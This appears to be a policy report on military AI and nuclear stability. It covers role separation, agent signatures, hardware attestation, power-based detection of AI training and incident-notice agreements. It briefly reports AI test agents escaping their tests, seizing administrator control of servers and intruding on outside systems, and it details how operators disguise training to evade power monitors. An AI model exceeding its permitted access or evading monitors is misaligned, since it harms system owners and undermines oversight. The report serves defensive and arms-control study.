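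Some of the claimed benefits would frighten a rival. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon circling over a forest could destroy a mobile missile launcher that the United States would otherwise target with two or three nuclear weapons. The United States might eventually need a smaller arsenal as a result. But the rival's nuclear force would become easier to destroy, which is how the crisis instability Acton describes begins. The Arms Control Association expects that a state in this position might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

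AI Frontiers argues that governments are unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, whether or not a rule forbids it. In its view, political leaders won't give up the most important decision of their lives, so Biden and Xi promised not to do something they would never have considered. Nuclear plans mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, so AI is much less useful there than in hunting for hidden drones. A study it cites found nothing about nuclear decisions in over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, though the most secret projects might not appear in published requests.

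*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) likewise reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is a good reason to expect that no machine will order a launch soon. It is less reassuring about misread roles, because planning and intelligence analysis are where a chatbot's mistake can most easily affect a grave decision unnoticed.

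### Separate weights and restricted versions

Rules about nuclear command don't cover a general-purpose model that influences nuclear command from outside, so armed forces that want to keep the roles apart also have to design their systems to do so. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) applies lessons from nuclear command to future forces of autonomous weapons. One lesson is containment, which means limiting how much of the force any compromised part can reach and ensuring that the parts don't all share one vulnerability. Applying this lesson to chatbots and planning software is an analogy, but shared flaws pose much the same problem there.

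Suppose ten military offices, one of them a missile-warning centre, use AI, and in any year an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a given set of weights. If all ten offices use the same weights, they have a 1 per cent chance of all failing together. If each uses unrelated weights, the chance of at least one failure rises to almost 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail is negligible. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Separate weights make sense for an army that can cope with scattered failures but not with all ten offices failing at once.

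Another reason for the warning centre to avoid a model that the public also uses is that an enemy can practise attacks on the public version for months, then try the successful ones on the military version. But millions of ordinary users will also expose some flaws that the developer can fix before an enemy exploits them.

Separate weights mainly help the operator, who can be more confident that a fault in the office model will stay there. A rival that learns which model does which job also gets a hint about the role. The cost of training a second leading model is a serious obstacle, and a cheaper one built for a single role would probably be less capable. An army could instead buy models from different companies, though it would need extra contracts and staff training. The models may still share blind spots if the companies trained them on much the same data.

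Companies have offered governments restricted versions of their models, but the public record only partly establishes whether these share weights with the general versions. A company can keep the same weights and change the filters and instructions around them, or it can fine-tune a copy. Claude Gov's better grasp of defence documents suggests that it is a fine-tuned copy. The weights behind ChatGPT Mil have not been publicly identified. Nothing published about these products suggests that a company trained any of them from scratch for government. Fine-tuning changes a copy's weights but starts from the original's, so the copy probably keeps many of the same flaws.

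Trusted-access programmes restrict who may use a model for sensitive work, so the provider no longer has to guess a user's purpose from the text of a request. The hackers who told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm would have found it harder to deceive a provider that checked. But vetting costs money, shuts out defenders who haven't enrolled before an attack, and fails when someone steals an approved user's login. A version that refuses less often also needs its own safety tests, because results from the public version may not apply to it. And knowing that a system is a restricted version doesn't identify its role, because Claude Gov could summarise a canteen budget and a war plan on the same day.

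### Networks, permissions and a deliberate change of role

Isolating networks keeps their data apart, but the same AI model can run on all of them. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, promising "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network" of his department. If the department uses the same few models throughout, isolation will protect its secrets but won't prevent a flaw in one model from affecting every network that uses it.

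Isolation helps the operator most, because it keeps outsiders away from the model and limits where a compromised model can go. The operator must pay for separate hardware and may wait longer for updates. The model can't search the web to check a fact, and its developer can't monitor it for problems. Isolation also fails when people wrongly believe it is in place, as they did in Anthropic's exercises. Even when a network is properly isolated, staff can still carry AI-written documents onto it from an office system.

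Limits on a model's tools and permissions come closer to setting its role. If a finance office's model can only read one folder and write to another, it can't send an order to a missile battery, whatever anyone types into it. Such limits help the operator, and they protect the owners of other systems, such as the Australian health portal, if they stop an agent from going beyond its task. They need little equipment, but they restrict what staff can do and may push impatient staff towards tools their employer can't see. Permissions can also fail against a capable agent, as happened when OpenAI's models took administrator control of a server. A model with no tools can still contribute to a disaster if a commander believes what it writes.

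An operator could also require a deliberate step before a system changes role. For example, two officers might have to approve the change with cryptographic keys before a planning model received live warning data. The system would then open a new session, record the time and label everything it produced, so the officer who received a report would know its origin. The model could also identify its role more reliably, because a signed notice is harder to forge than a sentence in a prompt. Each change would take perhaps a few minutes, and staff in a crisis would be tempted to avoid the delay by leaving the system permanently in its highest-stakes role. Every output would then carry the same label, and readers couldn't use it to tell the roles apart.

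Roles can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A warning centre might gradually come to rely on a logistics model's summaries without anyone asking for new permissions. Checking reports when they arrive would catch more of these cases. Commanders could extend the disclosure rule that Shanahan proposed for nuclear assessments by refusing any report that doesn't state whether AI contributed and in what role, though this would depend on report writers answering honestly.

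*SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, contains a legal basis for a similar separation. It defines "frontier" models separately from "high-consequence" applications, which are uses of AI that the defense secretary designates as carrying heightened risk, including any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Using the same model could therefore count as high-consequence for one task but not for another.

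Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, because these protect their control over their forces. They are more likely to resist checks on their own orders, such as a requirement for a second person's consent. If so, armed forces will build isolated networks and strict permissions without much prompting, but they may adopt the two-officer step and the right to refuse an unlabelled report only if the law requires them.

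### The dedicated system as a target

If a country does all of this and gives its missile-warning AI its own weights, building and staff, an enemy that wants to avoid nuclear escalation knows what to leave alone. It can attack the army's supply software without also blinding the country's early warning, which removes the cause of the incidental attacks Acton describes. But the separation also shows an enemy that wants to blind the country where to strike, and lets its hackers concentrate on one model instead of searching hundreds of ordinary systems. They might corrupt the model's training data long before a war, and the Arms Control Association warns that such tampering can be hard to rule out.

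Because weights are easy to copy, the owner can reduce this danger by keeping spare systems at several secret sites, but each copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. Secret sites also bring back some of the original ambiguity, because a rival that knows they exist may suspect every government data centre of being one.

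## Showing outsiders which role is active

American and Soviet arms-control negotiators faced a similar suspicion in the 1970s. Neither side could look inside the other's bombers, so they agreed that aircraft with different missions should look different from the outside.

### Bombers that had to look different

The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, capped each side's heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as flying tankers, but their type counted as a heavy bomber. To keep them out of the total, it promised to give them "functionally related observable differences", meaning changes that would show they could no longer do a heavy bomber's job. The United States had to be able to verify the changes by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. The changes also had to affect what the aircraft could do, so removing the bomb bay would count but painting a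 stripe on the tail would not.

The treaty was less strict about distinguishing existing bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, for which any external difference was enough. The United States gave its missile-carrying B-52Gs curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage. These made the bombers recognisable in photographs but had nothing to do with carrying missiles.

The treaty avoided some of the guesswork about missile launchers with a counting rule. If one launcher had been developed and tested for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted, whatever it held, so any ambiguity counted against the owner. The same rule would be useless for general-purpose models, because one copy in a missile-warning centre would make every office copy count as a catastrophic-stakes system.

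The cruise missiles themselves were harder to deal with. Robert O'Neill wrote in his introduction to Huisken's monograph on the negotiations that observers could not reliably deduce a cruise missile's range and warhead, "and therefore its role", from its exterior, its test flights or the aircraft carrying it. An AI model is more like the cruise missile than the bomber in this respect. Neither country ratified SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both honoured its terms until 1986.

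### Fins, switches and fifteen-minute inspections

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side remove a bomber from its nuclear total by converting it to conventional use. The United States converted 41 B-52Hs between 2015 and 2017. According to *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024), a nuclear-capable B-52H has a triangular fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of its rear fuselage, and a converted one does not. The fins are reportedly disused antennas from old jamming equipment.

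A mechanic could take the fins off a nuclear-armed bomber, so their absence proves nothing by itself. The evidence came from the treaty's verification procedures. The United States had to exhibit the first converted aircraft to Russian inspectors and keep each later one on the ground, open to inspection, for 30 days. Every bomber carried a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Barksdale Air Force Base's *New START mock inspection* (2010) describes a visit in which inspectors would choose three B-52s and spend 15 minutes on each. The chief American negotiator said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Inspections “More Intrusive” under New START* that inspectors could also use radiation detectors on objects inside the bomb bays.

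Even short inspections can deter cheating if the inspectors choose the aircraft. Suppose a base has 30 bombers without fins, five of which are secretly still nuclear-capable. An inspector who picked three at random would miss all five with probability (25 × 24 × 23)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 0.57. Four such visits would all miss them about one time in ten. The calculation assumes that an inspector can recognise a false conversion in 15 minutes, which Russia came to doubt.

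In 2018 Russia told the United States that it could not confirm that the converted bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. According to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, technicians had removed a code-enabling switch and its connection box, fitted a plate to block a replacement, taken off cable connectors and capped the wires. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, think the complaint concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay, whose functioning the inspectors had no agreed way to test. The treaty's signs were therefore weakest for the electronics, the part of the aircraft most like a computer.

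The conversions were also cheap to reverse. The air force estimates that restoring about 30 aircraft would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) notes that no legally binding limits replaced it. By then, Congress had authorised the air force to reconvert the bombers, and Air Force Global Strike Command had said it was ready to do so if the president ordered it.

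A sign also has to reach observers who know what it means. In March 2023 a Voice of America correspondent reported that a "nuclear-capable B-52" had exercised with South Korea. The nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen checked the South Korean video, saw no fins and identified the aircraft as one of the converted bombers.

Software lacks most of what made these signs credible. Bombers are few, numbered and confined to runways that satellites can photograph. A model has no fixed number of copies, so its operator could show inspectors one while running another. Random inspections would also work poorly, because inspectors can't count the copies they are sampling from.

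### Signatures for AI agents

Websites have the most developed digital signs. The oldest is a line of text giving a program's name, which anyone can fake. Published lists of network addresses are harder to fake but still confusing, because an agent's operator often rents its addresses from a cloud company that rents others to other customers.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic replacement. Their draft, which an Internet standards group adopted, adds to each web request a signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. The receiving website, or a security company in front of it, fetches the key and checks the signature. Signing a new request requires the matching private key, but a forger can steal that key or reuse a request that is already signed.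 If the signature covers only the website's name, anyone who observes one request can reuse its signature for any page on that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let cautious operators sign more of the request.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the key signed the message, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An agent with a bad reputation can set up another address. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a valid identity doesn't prove that an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same credentials.

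Other proposals ask agents to state their purpose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests signed labels for the agent, the user it represents and its intent, such as "personal-use". IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator can publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Signing such a statement prevents others from altering it, but doesn't make it true. Even a true statement may not help much. The OpenAI agent in the Australian health portal could have truthfully said that it was researching medical spending.

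Signatures would be more useful for separating an operator's own roles. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys. If a ministry's budget agent and its intelligence agent use the same key, an outside website can't tell them apart, and the ministry may not be able to either from its own logs. Separate keys would cost little, but a foreign government would still have to take the ministry's word for which key belonged to which job.

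### Declaring the addresses of tests

A company could run its hacking tests from fixed network addresses and share those addresses with likely victims or a national cybersecurity agency. A defender who saw an attack from one of them would know whom to call. With this system in place, Hugging Face might have found the source of the intrusion into its systems within hours.

However, a declared address identifies only traffic that leaves by the expected route. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests were supposed to stay away from real systems, so their operators had no reason to declare any addresses. An agent that takes over someone else's server also gets that server's address. The network's outer gateway could sign all outgoing traffic, expected or not, but this would fail once an agent controlled the gateway or found a way around it.

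Attackers could also use the list. If defenders learned to ignore scans from a published test address, an intruder who broke into the testing company could attack from that address. A sensible defender would still block the traffic and use the address only to decide whom to ask about it.

Companies could also prove afterwards that a test had been planned. Before starting, a company could write down the targets, tools and dates, keep the document secret, and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. If the test escaped, the company could release the document to show that it had not invented the explanation later. A government planning an attack could prepare a false test plan in the same way, so the document would have to contain details that investigators could check, such as the answers the agents were meant to find.

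### A red cross for computers

In 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross published plans for a digital emblem to mark the computers of hospitals and relief organisations. In one design, by researchers at ETH Zurich, a protected server sends out a signed message stating that it is protected. A government or another recognised authority signs an endorsement of the hospital's key. Military hackers can check both signatures before they act, without revealing that they are looking for an emblem, since few would check if it exposed them.

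A criminal can't easily forge the endorsement without an authority's private key. A government could knowingly endorse a military server, but the law of war forbids false use of the emblem, and treacherous use that kills or seriously injures someone is a war crime. Misusing the digital mark therefore carries a penalty that misusing an agent signature does not. The mark is still under development, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has begun work on a common standard.

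The emblem would show attackers that a hospital's AI system is protected, which would help with some false alarms. It can't mark most routine work, such as a finance office's, because that work is neither medical nor humanitarian. If a hospital's records and an army's targeting software run on the same cloud server, marking the whole server would be improper, and marking only the hospital's part might not save it from an attack on the rest.

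### What a chip can attest to

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) defines attestation for agents as cryptographic proof of such things as integrity, origin and "operational characteristics". In a hardware version, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights and standing instructions. The chip signs the hash together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that an old response can't be reused. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's public key and compares the hash with the one it expected.

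To forge the result, an operator would need to extract the chip's secret key, exploit a flaw in the chip or the measured software, or get help from the manufacturer. The first two are difficult, but more plausible when the operator owns the chip and can open it in a laboratory. The third is a political problem, because a Chinese inspector may not trust an American company's keys, and vice versa.

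*VET Your Agent* (2025) extends the idea from the model to the whole agent. Its "Agent Identity Document" lists the model and tools and how to verify each. A trading agent's document might name its model and the service that supplies its prices. The agent's identifier is a hash of the document, so the identifier changes if the operator declares a new tool. The document comes close to a label for a role because it covers the tools as well as the model.

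Even so, suppose that the clerk and the intelligence officer from the start of this report both use Model A with the instruction "summarise the attached documents accurately". Their systems would produce the same hash, because the documents that distinguish the two roles arrive later, with each request. Even a perfect attestation would therefore not tell an observer which system was the clerk's and which was the officer's. If the instructions differed, the hashes would show only that they differed, unless the operator revealed the text.

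Otsuka and colleagues write that credentials for running software authenticate "the container and not the content". A chip could also attest to the content by hashing every request, but the verifier would have to read the requests to learn their purpose. An operator could more easily attest to a restriction, for instance that the finance office's system has no connection to a sensor feed. This would help distinguish it from an intelligence system that needs the feed, whose operator couldn't truthfully claim the same restriction. But the attestation covers only the attested machines, and the owner may have others.

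### Telling training from serving users

Physical signs of computing work better for answering broader questions, such as whether a chip is training a model or serving its users (inference). In training, the chip processes examples, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. Inference involves only the first step.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier using these recordings could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which is limited by memory speed and produces a brief dip in power.

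Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The exception was a disguise that trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the updates with ordinary inference. The classifier caught that one 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

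The probe belongs to the inspector, but software on the chip can also report power use. Researchers have identified training from such reports with 98 per cent accuracy, though their detection rate fell to 43 per cent when the training was disguised most effectively. The larger weakness is that an operator can fake the reports or replay old ones.

A monitor can learn to recognise permitted work and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

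The operator can defeat this method while the inspector is recording what permitted work looks like. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 samples) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training. It still raised no alarm on declared work and recognised openly run training, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control the chip closely during that first half-hour.

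Few states would let a rival attach probes to individual chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what a meter on the whole building's power supply could reveal. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same cycle. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

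That rate would produce almost three false alarms a day if a monitor judged each of the 288 five-minute periods separately, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the readings over a day. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work done in each cycle defeated the five-minute test, hiding up to 73 per cent of samples. The combined readings still caught at least 87 per cent of day-long runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

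Large training runs leave traces in power use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. But they caution that new ways of spreading training over many sites may erase some of the differences.

### Why a military query looks like any other

These methods could help two states enforce a limit on training, but they are little use for telling a routine query from a military one, because both are inference. The chip draws more power while reading the prompt than while generating the answer, so an observer might estimate the lengths of the prompt and answer. But a long intelligence report and a long budget would look alike, since the two kinds of query don't differ by any step comparable to the weight update in training.

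Kimpson's monitor has the same limitation. A defence ministry could declare inference, let inspectors record it honestly, and switch from budgets to target lists the next day. The monitor would correctly raise no alarm, because the ministry would still be running inference, as declared.

Physical signals can sometimes reveal the text a model is processing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructs users' words from how certain models divide work among their internal parts. A sensor that did this reliably could tell a canteen budget from a war plan, but only by exposing the war plan, so no armed force would knowingly permit it. For training, by contrast, an inspector can learn the general kind of work without learning what the model is for.

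### Notices, hotlines and rules of the road

Governments can also explain an ambiguous activity in advance. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of missile launches that would leave their territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the date, launch area and impact area. Such a notice is easy to check because observers can use radar to see whether the missile follows the announced path. The notice also has to reach the radar operators, which Norway's 1995 announcement did not.

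The 1971 agreement also covered accidents. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an "unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a nuclear war, even if officials didn't yet know the cause. A similar rule for AI would suit cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI knew that a test had gone wrong well before it knew how far its agents had gone. A developer could first report that a test had gone wrong, that its reach was unknown and that more information would follow.

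The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. It also set out signals for ships working close together, required several days' warning of dangerous exercises, and had naval officers meet every year to review incidents. It was much easier to accept because it did not limit either fleet or require inspections on board.

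In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement on this model. They had in mind uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet another country's forces, perhaps with no officer nearby to sort out a misunderstanding. States would agree on how such machines should behave and how to communicate when something went wrong.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, distinguishes inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, in which a state didn't intend the act at all. An incidents agreement could address both. States would use notices to explain accidents and regular meetings to learn what alarms the other side.

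Extending the proposal to agents on computer networks would take work, because a warship's captain can see the other vessel and usually its flag, while a network defender may have only an address and some code. States would need to agree on what an identified test agent must do, such as stop when a system's owner objects, and to provide a contact who could halt it at any hour. The agreement would have to exclude espionage, because no government would announce its spies. A rival might then suspect that a supposed accident was espionage, but it would at least have someone to question.

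As of early December 2026, no public agreement between states requires notice of an escaped AI test, and Horowitz and Scharre's proposal has not been adopted. The existing hotlines and nuclear risk centres could carry such a message, but nobody is known to have set a form or a deadline for one. The EU's AI Act does require developers to report serious incidents to the Commission, and a California law of 2025, SB 53, gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These regulators may or may not tell a foreign victim. OpenAI and Anthropic did notify the victims they could reach, though Australia waited almost twelve weeks for notice.

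Fifteen days is reasonable for a public record but far too long for a crisis. An incident channel between governments would need a first notice within hours, even if some notices turned out to be unnecessary.

### Targets, copies and secrets

Marks can help an enemy choose targets, as dedicated systems do. Suppose a government has 1,000 AI systems, ten of them in catastrophic-stakes roles, and marks 95 per cent of the routine ones. That leaves about 50 routine systems unmarked, along with the ten, so an attacker who ignores marked systems has only about 60 to investigate. Criminals could likewise use digital emblems to find hospitals, which extortionists already often target.

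The B-52 fins suggest a partial answer. They showed which bombers could carry nuclear weapons but not which ones were carrying them, so the United States could keep its policy of neither confirming nor denying that weapons were on board. An AI mark might similarly show that a system had permission to receive warning data without showing when it received any. This would keep the details of its work hidden but still make the system easier to find. Notices of escaped tests avoid most of this problem because they concern systems that are already exposed.

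Cheats will also copy any useful mark. Cryptography makes copying harder but doesn't stop the rightful holder of a key from lying. In a crisis, even a modest rate of faking can make a mark useless. The power measurements are more reliable because disguise uses computing that the operator wants for something else. Nobody has found a comparable drawback to making a false statement about a query. Inspections and penalties might create one, as they did for the bombers, but governments would first have to agree on them.

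Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. New START's inspectors could use a radiation detector to learn whether an object was nuclear without learning how a warhead was built. The power meter offers similar protection for training, since it needs no access to the model or its data. But for an individual query, the text that would show the system's role is the same text that must stay secret. A trusted third party could read a sample of requests and report only their category, but two hostile states would have trouble agreeing on who that should be, and a state could send its most important requests to a machine the third party had never seen.

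| Sign or channel | Observer it serves | How hard to forge | Secrets exposed | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible changes to equipment | Rival states | Hard with inspections, easy without | Which equipment can do which job | Proven for bombers; no AI version |
| Signed agent requests | Website owners | Hard without the key; the stated purpose can be false | The provider's identity | In use; standard in draft |
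| Declared test addresses | Defenders of networks | Easy once an intruder controls the address | Where tests run | Possible now; no general system |
| Digital emblem | Military hackers | Hard without an endorser's key | Locations of protected computers | In development |
| Hardware attestation | Business partners, inspectors | Hard, though less so for the chip's owner | Model and configuration, if the hashes are explained | Available on some chips; no treaty use |
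| Power monitoring | Inspectors, rival states | Costly for large training runs; no help with queries | Timing and amount of computing | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Notice of tests and accidents | Rival states, victims | Easy to lie, but investigators can check some details | That a test failed, and roughly how | Some domestic reporting; no public agreement between states |
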